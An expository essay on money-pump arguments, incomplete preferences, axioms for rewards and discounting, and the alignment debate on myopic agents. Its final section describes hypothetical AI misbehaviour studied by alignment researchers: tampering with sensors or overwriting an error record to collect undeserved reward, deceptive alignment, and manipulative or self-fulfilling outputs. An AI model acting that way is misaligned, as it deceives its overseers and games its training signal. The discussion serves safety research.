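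Another escape is a rule that the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls self-regulation: where it can, the agent avoids any option that may lead to an outcome it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the outcomes. This rule forbids paying for A in the upfront pump. Gustafsson answers it with a pump in which the agent holds a lottery ticket that gives A, B or C with equal chances. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to go away for one fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the prize for the next item in the cycle for two fees, and the agent will accept. The agent therefore faces the same lottery either way, less one fee if it pays now and less two if it refuses. In a direct choice it would reject both prospects in favour of the free ticket, so the rule can't exclude either, and the agent pays the one fee to avoid losing two.

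Rabinowicz, who had revived the pump, doubted that it proves irrationality. Imagine a wife who prefers B to A and A to C, and a husband who prefers C to B. A trader can swap their joint property A for B, B for C, and C for A, charging for each swap, although neither of them has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz suggests that one agent at different times may resemble such a couple. Each of its decisions can be rational even though together they lose money, because rationality applies to the decision being made and doesn't guarantee control over later ones. He concedes that, unlike the couple, an agent with cyclic preferences expects to have the same preferences throughout. Gustafsson stresses this difference when he rejects a similar comparison with two players who each pursue their own interests. If the agent's earlier and later selves have the same preferences and know what has already happened,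 only the structure of those preferences can bring them into conflict.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

Agents with cyclic preferences violate expected utility theory, and so do agents with incomplete preferences. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems*, published by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in 2023, gives the example of an agent that has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollar bills would make it prefer that pot. If it still prefers neither after the dollar is added, it has what the literature calls a preferential gap.

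Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but can't rank either against B. No utility function can represent these preferences if "no preference" means "equal utility". A and B would need the same utility, and so would B and A⁻, so A and A⁻ would have equal utility even though the agent prefers A.

Gustafsson traces the simplest pump for such agents to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent holds A and may exchange it for B, and then B for A⁻. Neither exchange goes against a preference, but an agent that makes both finishes with A⁻ when it could have kept A. Unlike the cyclic agent, it can also refuse either exchange without going against a preference, so an exploiter may end up having only swapped B for A.

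To build a pump that compels the agent, Gustafsson first locates the mistake in trading A for B and then B for A⁻. He thinks it is in the first exchange, because by the second, A is gone and the agent doesn't prefer B to A⁻. The agent's later choices can't change whether the first exchange was rational, so it was a mistake even if the agent then keeps B. Gustafsson generalises this into a principle of precaution: an agent should not take a step that can't lead to anything better than the alternative but might lead, through choices that are each permissible, to something worse.

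Precaution protects the agent from Chang's pump but exposes it to another, which has four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series. The agent starts with A (the egg) and is offered, in order, A⁻ (the egg less a dollar), A⁻⁻ (the egg less two dollars), B (the album) and B⁻ (the album less a dollar). At the fourth offer, it might keep A or take B⁻. At the third, refusing might leave it with B⁻ and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so it would take B. At the second, it faces a choice between A⁻⁻ and, in effect, B, and might choose either. At the first, refusing might leave it with A⁻⁻ and can't lead to anything it prefers to A⁻, so it takes A⁻ and ends up with the egg it already had, less a dollar.

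Gustafsson's case for the other axioms of expected utility theory depends on this argument because that case assumes completeness, though his case against cycles does not. Even assuming completeness, he describes his argument for the continuity axiom as only almost a money-pump argument.

### Avoiding bad outcomes without a utility function

Thornley's post was aimed at a line of reasoning about advanced AI. Its proponents held that capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies and must therefore maximise expected utility. Thornley's objection that no theorem supports the second step rests on what each of the cited results establishes:

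| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility maximisation | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
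| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness. Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with losses, but they need extra premises, one of which Thornley denied.

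He proposed that an agent with gaps follow a policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, an agent that has given up A for B will refuse A⁻. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has refused B will not take B⁻, and one that has refused A⁻ will not take A⁻⁻. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, and the agent has no reason to pay.

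The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left only C, which the agent likes even less than B. But by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse, and would have kept A.

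Gustafsson's book contains a reply to policies of this kind. At the last step of Chang's pump, the agent's earlier possession of A is a sunk cost, so taking A⁻ isn't irrational if the agent doesn't prefer B to A⁻. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that rationality demands the policy. Thornley, however, is asking what a capable agent will do, and an agent that can protect itself without choosing against its preferences has good reason to adopt the policy, whether or not it would be irrational to drop it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, makes a similar objection for agents with cyclic preferences. But a cyclic agent that uses its memory to keep A in the upfront pump must refuse C, which it prefers to A.

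Avoiding dominated strategies therefore doesn't force an agent to maximise expected utility. Some commenters thought the exception unimportant. They argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences lacks only a rule for breaking ties, and that adding any such rule turns it into an expected utility maximiser. One of them added that for any capable agent with gaps there is an equally capable agent without them, which will often be simpler. That may be a good reason to expect complete preferences, but unlike the original reason, it doesn't involve any loss to the agent with gaps.

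### Contracts that fill the gaps

The most detailed reply, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), tried to show that agents with incomplete preferences still incur a loss. It withdrew the claim in Wentworth's earlier essay, *Why Subagents?*, that such preferences need not leave an agent open to exploitation. Wentworth and Lorell had a practical motive, because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that accept being shut down.

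In their example, two friends, John and David, must share a pizza. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, and David values them at 1, 2 and 3. They exchange one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni.

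Wentworth and Lorell propose that the friends sign a contract in advance, under which each gives up a veto with some probability. In a simplified case, the friends start with anchovy 80 per cent of the time and mushroom 20 per cent of the time. They then receive one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
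|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both always give up the veto | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John always does, David one time in four | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

David would reject the second arrangement. The third leaves the share of anchovy unchanged and turns all the mushroom into pepperoni, so both friends gain. The contract gives the pair a complete ranking, though chance partly decides which one. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If so, an agent with such gaps in its ranking can always gain by filling them, and only a utility maximiser has no gains of this kind left to make.

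They also point out an oddity in their set-up, which they call "inconsistent myopia". John and David consider the whole series of future trades when they sign the contract, but during each trade they consider only whether the new pizza is better than the present one.

Thornley built his answer on this oddity. If an agent with gaps can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it will accept the anchovy as a step towards something it prefers to mushroom, and it needs no contract. If it can't see that far, it will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it has, so it will have no reason to change. The remaining case is a short-sighted agent shaped by a far-sighted designer or a process such as evolution. Wentworth and Lorell had mentioned this case, and Thornley accepted that such a designer might fill the gaps. But the designer has to know which offers are likely. Suppose that half the time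 an agent that chose B would later have received an improved A, and half the time an agent that chose A would later have received an improved B. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for any p, so fixing the agent's choice in advance gains nothing.

Wentworth replied that an agent following Thornley's policy completes its preferences anyway, one decision at a time. Each option it turns down rules out some later choices, and after enough decisions it may behave as if it had ranked everything. The participants called this "trammelling".

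*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalises the dispute. It calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. An agent that refuses every trade across a preferential gap is safe from Chang's pump, but it is not opportunistic if trading A for B would have led to an improved A. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers whole plans. It keeps those that are acceptable at the moment of choice and discards any that, at an earlier point, was worse than another available plan. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off.

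The rule extends one that Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule always selects something if the preferences satisfy a condition weaker than transitivity. Under this condition, if a chain of "at least as good as" comparisons leads from one option to another, the second cannot be strictly preferred to the first.

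Wentworth had suggested that the small decision trees in these examples are misleading because they rest on the unstated assumption that most trades will never come up. Petersen answered that his results hold for trees of any size. They also cover agents that are mistaken about which tree they are in. Such an agent can still do badly, but the cause is its ignorance, and complete preferences would not have helped.

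A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely "frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent settles on a plan at the first step and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Within a single run this is hard to deny, because any plan that no other plan beats ranks first in some complete ordering. But the agent's choices across different situations still differ from those of an agent with complete preferences. It reliably chooses the egg with an extra dollar over the egg alone, yet it may choose either way between the album and each of them. No single utility function can rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone and also tie both with the album.

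### Whether the agent cares how the series ends

Everyone in this dispute assumes an agent that cares about what it will have when the offers stop. Good preferences alone don't guarantee this foresight. Gustafsson discusses an agent that prefers more money to less, so its preferences are complete and transitive. An exploiter offers it an endless series of increases. The agent may stop at any point and keep its gains, but if it accepts every offer, it must hand everything back and pay a penalty. An agent that ignores later offers will accept every increase and lose. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight would avoid this, because if it were going to accept every later offer, it would do better to refuse the first.

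Foresight helps only if the end of the series matters to the agent. A strictly myopic agent, with γ = 0, gives weight only to what it holds after the next step. If it has the candidate's cyclic preferences over holdings, it makes the same three trades as he does in the classic pump, even if it foresees all of them. At the first offer it prefers holding C − f to holding A after the next step, and it gives no weight to what it will hold two steps later. By its standards at that moment, the route that ends in A − 3f is better than keeping A throughout.

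Gustafsson's principle against paying for what one could keep for free applies only to an agent that prefers the free outcome, and he defines an outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about. The candidate cares about the contract and the money he leaves the office with, so he has lost $60 by his own standards. For the agent with γ = 0, an outcome covers only one step, and by the end of that step it has what it wanted. After the third trade it would like the fees back, but it gave that later preference no weight when it made the first trade.

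The exploiter can bring the loss within the agent's horizon by making all three offers before the next step. If the agent cares only about what it holds at noon, three trades before noon leave it with A − 3f at noon, so its cyclic preferences have lost it something it cares about. It can avoid this loss by ranking A, B and C consistently as holdings at noon. An agent that does so can still give up 1,000 next week for 1 today, and no money pump shows that this is a mistake.

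## Axioms for reward and discounting, 2019 to 2022

Money-pump arguments concern what an agent holds when a series of trades ends, while reinforcement learning programs usually pursue a discounted total of the rewards they collect along the way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. Three papers written between 2019 and 2022 worked out which preferences fit this hypothesis.

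The three papers also derive the discount factor from preferences, which is unusual in their field. Economists regard the factor as part of a person's preferences, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, but programmers use it partly to make algorithms converge and often treat it as a setting to tune. Because the papers derive the factor, we can check in their theorems whether consistency sets a minimum amount of foresight.

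### Why expected utility is not enough

The expected utility theorem can assign a utility to every trajectory, but it doesn't relate those utilities to one another. An agent that makes 20 two-way choices has 1,048,576 possible trajectories, each with its own utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that we could turn these utilities into rewards by defining each step's reward as the change in utility it brings. But that reward depends on everything that happened before the step. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, requires a further axiom. In all three papers, this axiom restricts how a shared beginning can affect the choice between two endings.

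### A discount for each state and action

Pitis ranked pairs of a state and a policy instead of trajectories because the pairs include risk, whereas a trajectory records only what happened. If a walker crosses thin ice safely, it is unclear whether to judge the crossing by the safe arrival or by the risk, an issue Machina raised about risks already run.

Pitis added three axioms to the usual four. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions requires the agent to be indifferent between two policies that produce the same behaviour from its current state. Dynamic consistency requires that taking an action leave the agent's ranking of later plans unchanged. Horizon continuity concerns an agent that follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility of doing this must approach the utility of never switching.

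Dynamic consistency requires the agent to follow its plans. Horizon continuity is the only axiom that requires impatience, and it requires very little. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.999999 satisfies it, as does an agent with a discount factor of 1 in a task that ends.

The formula follows from dynamic consistency in a few lines. Before taking action a in state s, the agent ranks its later plans by the utility of taking a and then following each plan. After taking a, it ranks them by their expected utility from the next state. The two rankings must agree, for lotteries over plans as well as for single plans. Since only the zero point and unit of a utility function are free, one utility equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

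U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

Here Π is the later plan and s′ is the next state. The constant R is the reward, and the multiple Γ (capital gamma) is the discount. Under this argument, Γ can vary with the state and action.

Pitis gives an example that no constant discount factor fits. A walker moves along a cliff with three parallel paths and can drop down one path at a time but can't climb back. Walking forever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path. From the high path, dropping to the low path as fast as possible is worth 70, and taking one step along the high path first is worth 60. From the middle path, dropping immediately is worth 80, and taking one step along the middle path first is worth 70.

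If γ is constant, the reward must be 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path and 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so walking the middle path for ever would be worth more than walking the high path for ever, which contradicts the walker's preferences. The values fit if Γ is 0.5 for steps along the high path, 0.875 for steps along the middle path and 0.9 for every other move.

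Pitis attaches each discount to a particular step, whereas Strotz's weights move with the present date, so Strotz's proof that only a constant discount keeps a planner to her original plan does not apply here. Suppose the traveller with 110 litres of water applies a discount of 1/2 between day 0 and day 1, and 2/3 between day 1 and day 2. On day 0 her weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so she plans to drink 60, 30 and 20 litres, as before. On day 1 her weights for the remaining days are 1 and 2/3. These have the same ratio as 1/2 and 1/3, so she drinks 30 and 20 litres as planned. Economists also use discounts of this kind. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Stachurski and Zhang with extending standard dynamic programming methods to discounts that depend on the state.

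An agent can therefore be patient in some states and almost indifferent to the future in others without reversing a plan. However, Γ can't be 0, because the agent would then be indifferent, before an action, between plans that it ranks differently afterwards. The only exception is an action after which the agent doesn't care what happens, in which case Γ can take any value.

Γ can also exceed 1 at some steps. In a variant of the cliff example, each step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a Γ of 1.2, but the walker has a 50% chance of tripping and sliding to the middle path. If the walker stays on the high path until it trips and then heads for the low path, the plan's value is U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), where 80 is the value after tripping. This gives U = 182.5. The value is finite because the walker stays on the high path only half the time, so each further step there counts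 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times as much as the one before.

Meyer and Epstein had earlier derived the same formula with the discount limited to at most 1. They assumed that every trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. This rules out discounts above 1, because repeating a step with such a discount in front of a trajectory can increase the size of its utility without limit. Pitis replies that an agent need not rank impossible trajectories, just as a chess program need not evaluate a game in which one player plays e4 on every move. His reply works for the walker, who is certain to trip eventually. It would not help an agent that could repeat a step with a discount above 1 at will, because horizon continuity requires discounting in the long run.

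### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar formula with one extra axiom, which they call memorylessness. It requires that if two trajectories share a beginning, the agent ranks them in the same order as it would rank their endings alone. They define the agent's preferences over lotteries on finite trajectories, which they consider simpler than pairs of states and policies.

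Suppose a robot starts in a hall, visits either a library or a kitchen, returns to the hall and makes a second visit. If it could make only one visit, it would prefer the library. The trajectories "kitchen, then library" and "kitchen, then kitchen" share their first visit. By memorylessness, the robot must prefer the library for its second visit, whichever room it visited first.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy memorylessness and the four usual axioms if and only if their utility has the form

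u(t then τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where t is a step, τ is the trajectory that follows, r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier. Let a library visit be worth 3 and a kitchen visit 2, treat each visit and return as one step, and set m to 0.5. Then "kitchen, then library" is worth 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and "kitchen, then kitchen" is worth 3. The shared beginning has halved the difference between the endings without changing its sign. With m = 2 the values are 8 and 6, so the difference has doubled. With m = 0 it would disappear, which memorylessness forbids.

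Memorylessness is the only axiom that requires consistency over time, and no axiom requires impatience. The theorem holds without an impatience axiom because a sum over a finite trajectory is always finite. For infinite trajectories, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the limit of the utilities of longer and longer initial segments and assume that it exists.

The axiom does not constrain trajectories that begin differently. Suppose a library visit multiplies everything after it by 0.1, and a kitchen visit multiplies it by 1. Two library visits are then worth 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.3 and two kitchen visits are worth 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, although the robot prefers the library at each visit. To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose a stronger axiom, additivity. It implies that the agent can optimise each part of a trajectory without considering the parts already fixed, and makes m equal to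 1 everywhere.

An additive agent values a reward equally whenever it arrives, but may still act impatiently if it expects the run to end early. In the 1-or-10 problem, if there is a 50 per cent chance at each step that the run ends, waiting is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25. An agent with γ = 0.5 that is certain to survive gives waiting the same value. An agent that seems to prefer early rewards may therefore be acting on a belief about whether it will survive to receive later ones.

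### An axiom about how much preferences differ

Bowling and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2022, ranked lotteries over histories of observations and actions. Their additional axiom, temporal γ-indifference, uses lotteries to compare sizes of preferences. Let A and B be two continuations, t a step that might come before them, and γ(t) a number between 0 and 1. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries:

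- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B alone;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A alone.

The lotteries have equal value exactly when putting t first multiplies the difference in utility between A and B by γ(t). For the robot with a discount of 0.5, t could be a kitchen visit, A a library visit and B another kitchen visit. The first lottery is then worth 2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 3, and the second is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 3 = 3.

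Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is the history that follows t. The fifth axiom carries both consistency and impatience. Since γ(t) is never negative, a shared first step can't reverse the order of two continuations, and since it never exceeds 1, the step can't increase the difference between them. The theorem does not derive these limits, because the authors wrote them into the axiom.

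A discount of 0 is therefore allowed. If γ(t) is 0 for every step, both lotteries are worth r(t), and the axiom holds. A strictly myopic agent satisfies all five axioms.

The same agent violates memorylessness. It may prefer the library to the kitchen for its first visit, but once the first visit is fixed, it is indifferent about the second. Bowling and colleagues state that their axioms become equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may take any value from 0 upwards. But their proof covers only values above 0, and the strictly myopic agent is a counterexample at 0. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, avoid the problem by revising memorylessness so that each event either preserves the agent's ranking of what may follow or makes the agent indifferent to everything that follows. They call the second kind of event terminal, and its multiplier is 0.

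The discount factor γ can also be 1, even in a task that never ends. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if, from some point on, the history it has produced so far is always preferable. In the looping version of the 1-or-10 problem, taking the small reward has earned more for the first three steps. From the fourth step on, waiting has always earned more, so an agent with γ = 1 prefers to wait. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this as one natural way to compare policies in endless tasks, but not the only one.

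### A goal that needs memory

If the robot has two visits and its goal is to see both rooms, it prefers the library after visiting the kitchen and the kitchen after visiting the library. Memorylessness requires the same preference in both cases, so no choice of r and m can represent this goal. A policy that depends only on the robot's location can't reliably achieve it either. If the policy always picks the same door, the robot sees one room twice, and if it picks either door with equal probability, the robot sees both rooms half the time.

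Adding the rooms already visited to the state solves the problem:

| State | Reward for visiting the library | Reward for visiting the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, nothing visited | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, library visited | 0 | 1 |
| Hall, kitchen visited | 1 | 0 |
| Hall, both visited | 0 | 0 |

The hall after a library visit and the hall after a kitchen visit are now different states, so the axiom no longer requires the same choice in both. Each reward depends only on the current state and action, and a plan to visit both rooms is best under any constant discount above 0.

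Pitis describes a general version of this repair. It merges two histories into one state only if they end in the same place and the agent ranks everything it could do next in the same way after both. Under this rule, the robot needs four versions of the hall. With ten rooms it would need 1,024, and some preferences require infinitely many states even when the environment has finitely many. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds the memory into dynamic consistency by comparing continuations together with an updated summary of the past.

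The axiom rules out less when the state includes more of the history. If the state contains the whole history, each state can be reached in only one way, so the axiom allows any expected utility ranking of complete runs. The same difficulty later arose for the theorem about final-state values.

Memory can also be necessary when an agent combines two goals that are consistent on their own. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that can work or play each day. Play gives 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 a day with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two totals:

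| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Today the agent's best plan is to play once and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up with the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves more generally that if the goals may have different discount factors and every goal has some influence, no combined ranking can satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency while being indifferent whenever every goal is indifferent.

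His solution again enlarges the state, and it requires one extra parameter for each goal. For example, the agent can remember how far it has discounted each goal since the first day. On the second day, it gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

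### How far ahead the agent must care

All three results produce a discount that may vary from one step to the next, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. To obtain a constant factor, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman put the same γ, between 0 and 1, into the indifference axiom for every event. As with Koopmans's stationarity, this makes the factor constant without selecting its value. The theorems differ mainly in how they treat extreme values:

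| Discount | Pitis | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Bowling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every step | no | no | yes |
| 0.001 at every step | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 at every step, where choices matter for ever | no | yes, over finite trajectories | yes |
| 1.2 at some steps | yes, with discounting in the long run | yes | no |

The disagreement over whether the discount factor can be 0 has little practical importance, because an agent with a factor of 0.001 satisfies all three sets of axioms and is almost as short-sighted as one with a factor of 0. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes the goal satisfies the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues, and should ask whether that is appropriate. These axioms restrict the form of the goal, excluding "visit both rooms" unless the state includes memory, but they do not require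 the agent to care about anything beyond the next step.

An agent's optimal policy may not reveal how far ahead the agent cares. Pitis proves that if an agent satisfies his axioms and has an optimal policy, then for any constant discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal. With γ = 0, the reward for each action is its full long-term value. In the 1-or-10 problem, an immediate reward of 1.25 for waiting makes a strictly myopic agent wait, just as an agent with γ = 0.5 does under the original rewards.

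The two agents value suboptimal plans differently. Suppose an agent can quit after waiting one step and receive nothing more. This plan is worth 0 to the agent with γ = 0.5, but 1.25 to the myopic agent. Pitis considers such differences potentially serious, because a real agent may never find the optimal policy and must then choose among suboptimal ones.

Researchers who want far-sighted preferences have to assume them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) has an axiom that a person's preferences over endless trajectories follow some reward function as the discount factor approaches 1. A plan with a higher long-run average reward then always ranks above one with a lower average. In the looping 1-or-10 problem, waiting therefore ranks above taking the small reward. An agent with γ = 0.5 has the opposite preference and still satisfies the axioms of all three earlier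 papers.

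## The debate on myopic training, 2019 to 2025

If consistency doesn't oblige an agent to care about the distant future, a designer may be free to build one that ignores it. From 2019, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, thought such agents might be safer. A harmful plan with several steps usually requires giving something up at first. For example, a program might spend ten moves disabling a sensor so that it can collect undeserved reward on the eleventh. An agent that counts only the current reward has no reason to do this. Evan Hubinger, whose use of the word "myopia" prompted much of the discussion, was also worried about deceptive alignment, in which a system whose goals extend beyond its training behaves well during training, giving up something now so that it can pursue those goals later.

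### Using some effects and ignoring others

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski observed that useful systems often ignore some ways of getting a better score. For example, a forecaster could become more accurate by changing the world to fit its forecasts, but people want it to do so only by improving the forecasts themselves. Demski called an agent "partial" if it optimises through some effects of its output but not others.

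One of his examples comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player's strategy x affects their payoff directly, and also indirectly if the opponents know x and adjust to it. Let u(x, y) be the payoff from playing x when the opponents expect y. An equilibrium strategy x maximises u over its first argument only, with the opponents' expectation held fixed at x. A full agent would maximise u(x, x), which takes the opponents' adjustment into account. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver known for going straight can make the other swerve, and the equilibrium calculation leaves out this advantage.

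Supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, is one-sided in the same way. Suppose a program answers two questions, and honest answers give it an error of 1 on each. A misleading first answer would raise the first error to 1.2 but alter the data so that the second error fell to 0.3, reducing the total from 2 to 1.5. Supervised learning adjusts whatever produced the first answer using only the first error, so it discourages the misleading answer. Reinforcement learning with γ = 1 would encourage that answer, because it assigns the total error to it.

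Demski allowed that a supervised program might drift into manipulation by accident, if the parts that give a misleading answer to one question also happen to exploit the easier question that follows. He thought this would be fragile, because other parts could exploit the second question without being penalised for the misleading answer to the first, and training would tend to favour those parts.

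Demski found it puzzling that partial agents exist, since a selection process ought to favour whatever scores best by any means. He tentatively suggested that learning requires doing similar things repeatedly and getting feedback, which divides experience into episodes, and that credit is rarely assigned across episodes. Commenters on the essay described a danger that remains within a single episode. Training might produce a program whose own goal is a low recorded error. Once capable enough, the program could use its current answer to take control of the computer and overwrite the record. Myopia doesn't rule this out, because the plan lowers the recorded error on the current question. Demski agreed, and concluded that myopia might be a weaker condition than optimising in one direction only.

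Later in 2019 he proposed a definition. Let fₙ(i) be the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. The agent is myopic if the weight it gives a reward depends on which decision it is making, so that its decisions conflict. If each decision's weights can be rescaled, an agent with a constant γ above 0, however small, is not myopic, because the weights keep the same proportions from one decision to the next. With γ = 0, the first decision gives the second reward no weight and the second decision gives it full weight, so the agent is myopic. The definition captures conflict between an agent's decisions, which is the property Strotz studied, but little about how far ahead the agent looks.

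Demski saw that it also misses self-fulfilling forecasts. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure, and a strictly myopic forecaster could choose it for that reason, since the gain in accuracy comes on the current question. Hubinger suggested that the goal should concern only the agent's output and disregard everything the output causes. Demski worried that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected consequences.

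### Long-run value paid as an immediate reward

The conversion that worried Demski is exact. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

By the Bellman condition, a far-sighted agent acts optimally if it takes an action with the highest Q in every state. Now give a second agent the immediate reward Q(s, a) for each action and set its discount factor to 0. Its total for action a is

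Q(s, a) + 0 × (everything later) = Q(s, a)

so it ranks the actions in every state exactly as the first agent does. The two agents make the same choices and are indifferent in the same places. Pitis's theorem that a reward function exists for every discount factor uses this construction when γ = 0.

Suppose an agent with a bag of seed can sell most of it for a reward of 3 or plant it all for no immediate reward. At the second step, it can harvest or rest. Harvesting gives a reward of 10 after planting and 1 after selling, and resting gives none. With γ = 0.5, the long-run value is 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 for selling and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for planting.

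| State | Action | Original reward r | Long-run value Q | Shaped reward, Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | sell | 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Start | plant | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After selling | harvest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After selling | rest | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| After planting | harvest | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After planting | rest | 0 | 0 | −10 |

An agent with γ = 0 sells if it receives the original rewards. If it receives Q instead, it plants and then harvests, like the far-sighted agent.

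The last column comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide a learner towards a distant goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step without changing which policy is best. Φ (phi) can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the run. Over two steps the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

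because s₂ is the end. Every plan from s₀ changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Longer runs cancel in the same way.

In general, the agent must keep its original γ for this to work. But if Φ is the value function V, the expected shaped reward is r + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals Q(s, a) − V(s). The best action in each state then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can choose correctly without looking ahead.

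The reward and the discount factor have to change together. If selling paid 5 instead of 3, its long-run value would be 5.5 and the far-sighted agent would sell. An agent that received Q as its reward but kept γ = 0.5 would count the harvest twice. It would plant, because it would value planting at 5 + 5 = 10 and selling at 5.5 + 0.5 = 6.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2020 that the conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a supervisor gives every action a score M(s, a) and trains an agent with γ = 0 on these scores. The reward

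R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

makes M the long-run value function of an agent with discount factor γ. This follows from the Bellman condition, because adding the discounted value of the next state cancels the second term and leaves M(s, a). In the seed problem, suppose the supervisor scores selling at 2 and planting at 4, and gives the second-step actions their original rewards. The converted rewards are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for selling and 4 − 5 = −1 for planting. An agent with γ = 0.5 then gets totals of 2 and 4, the supervisor's scores.

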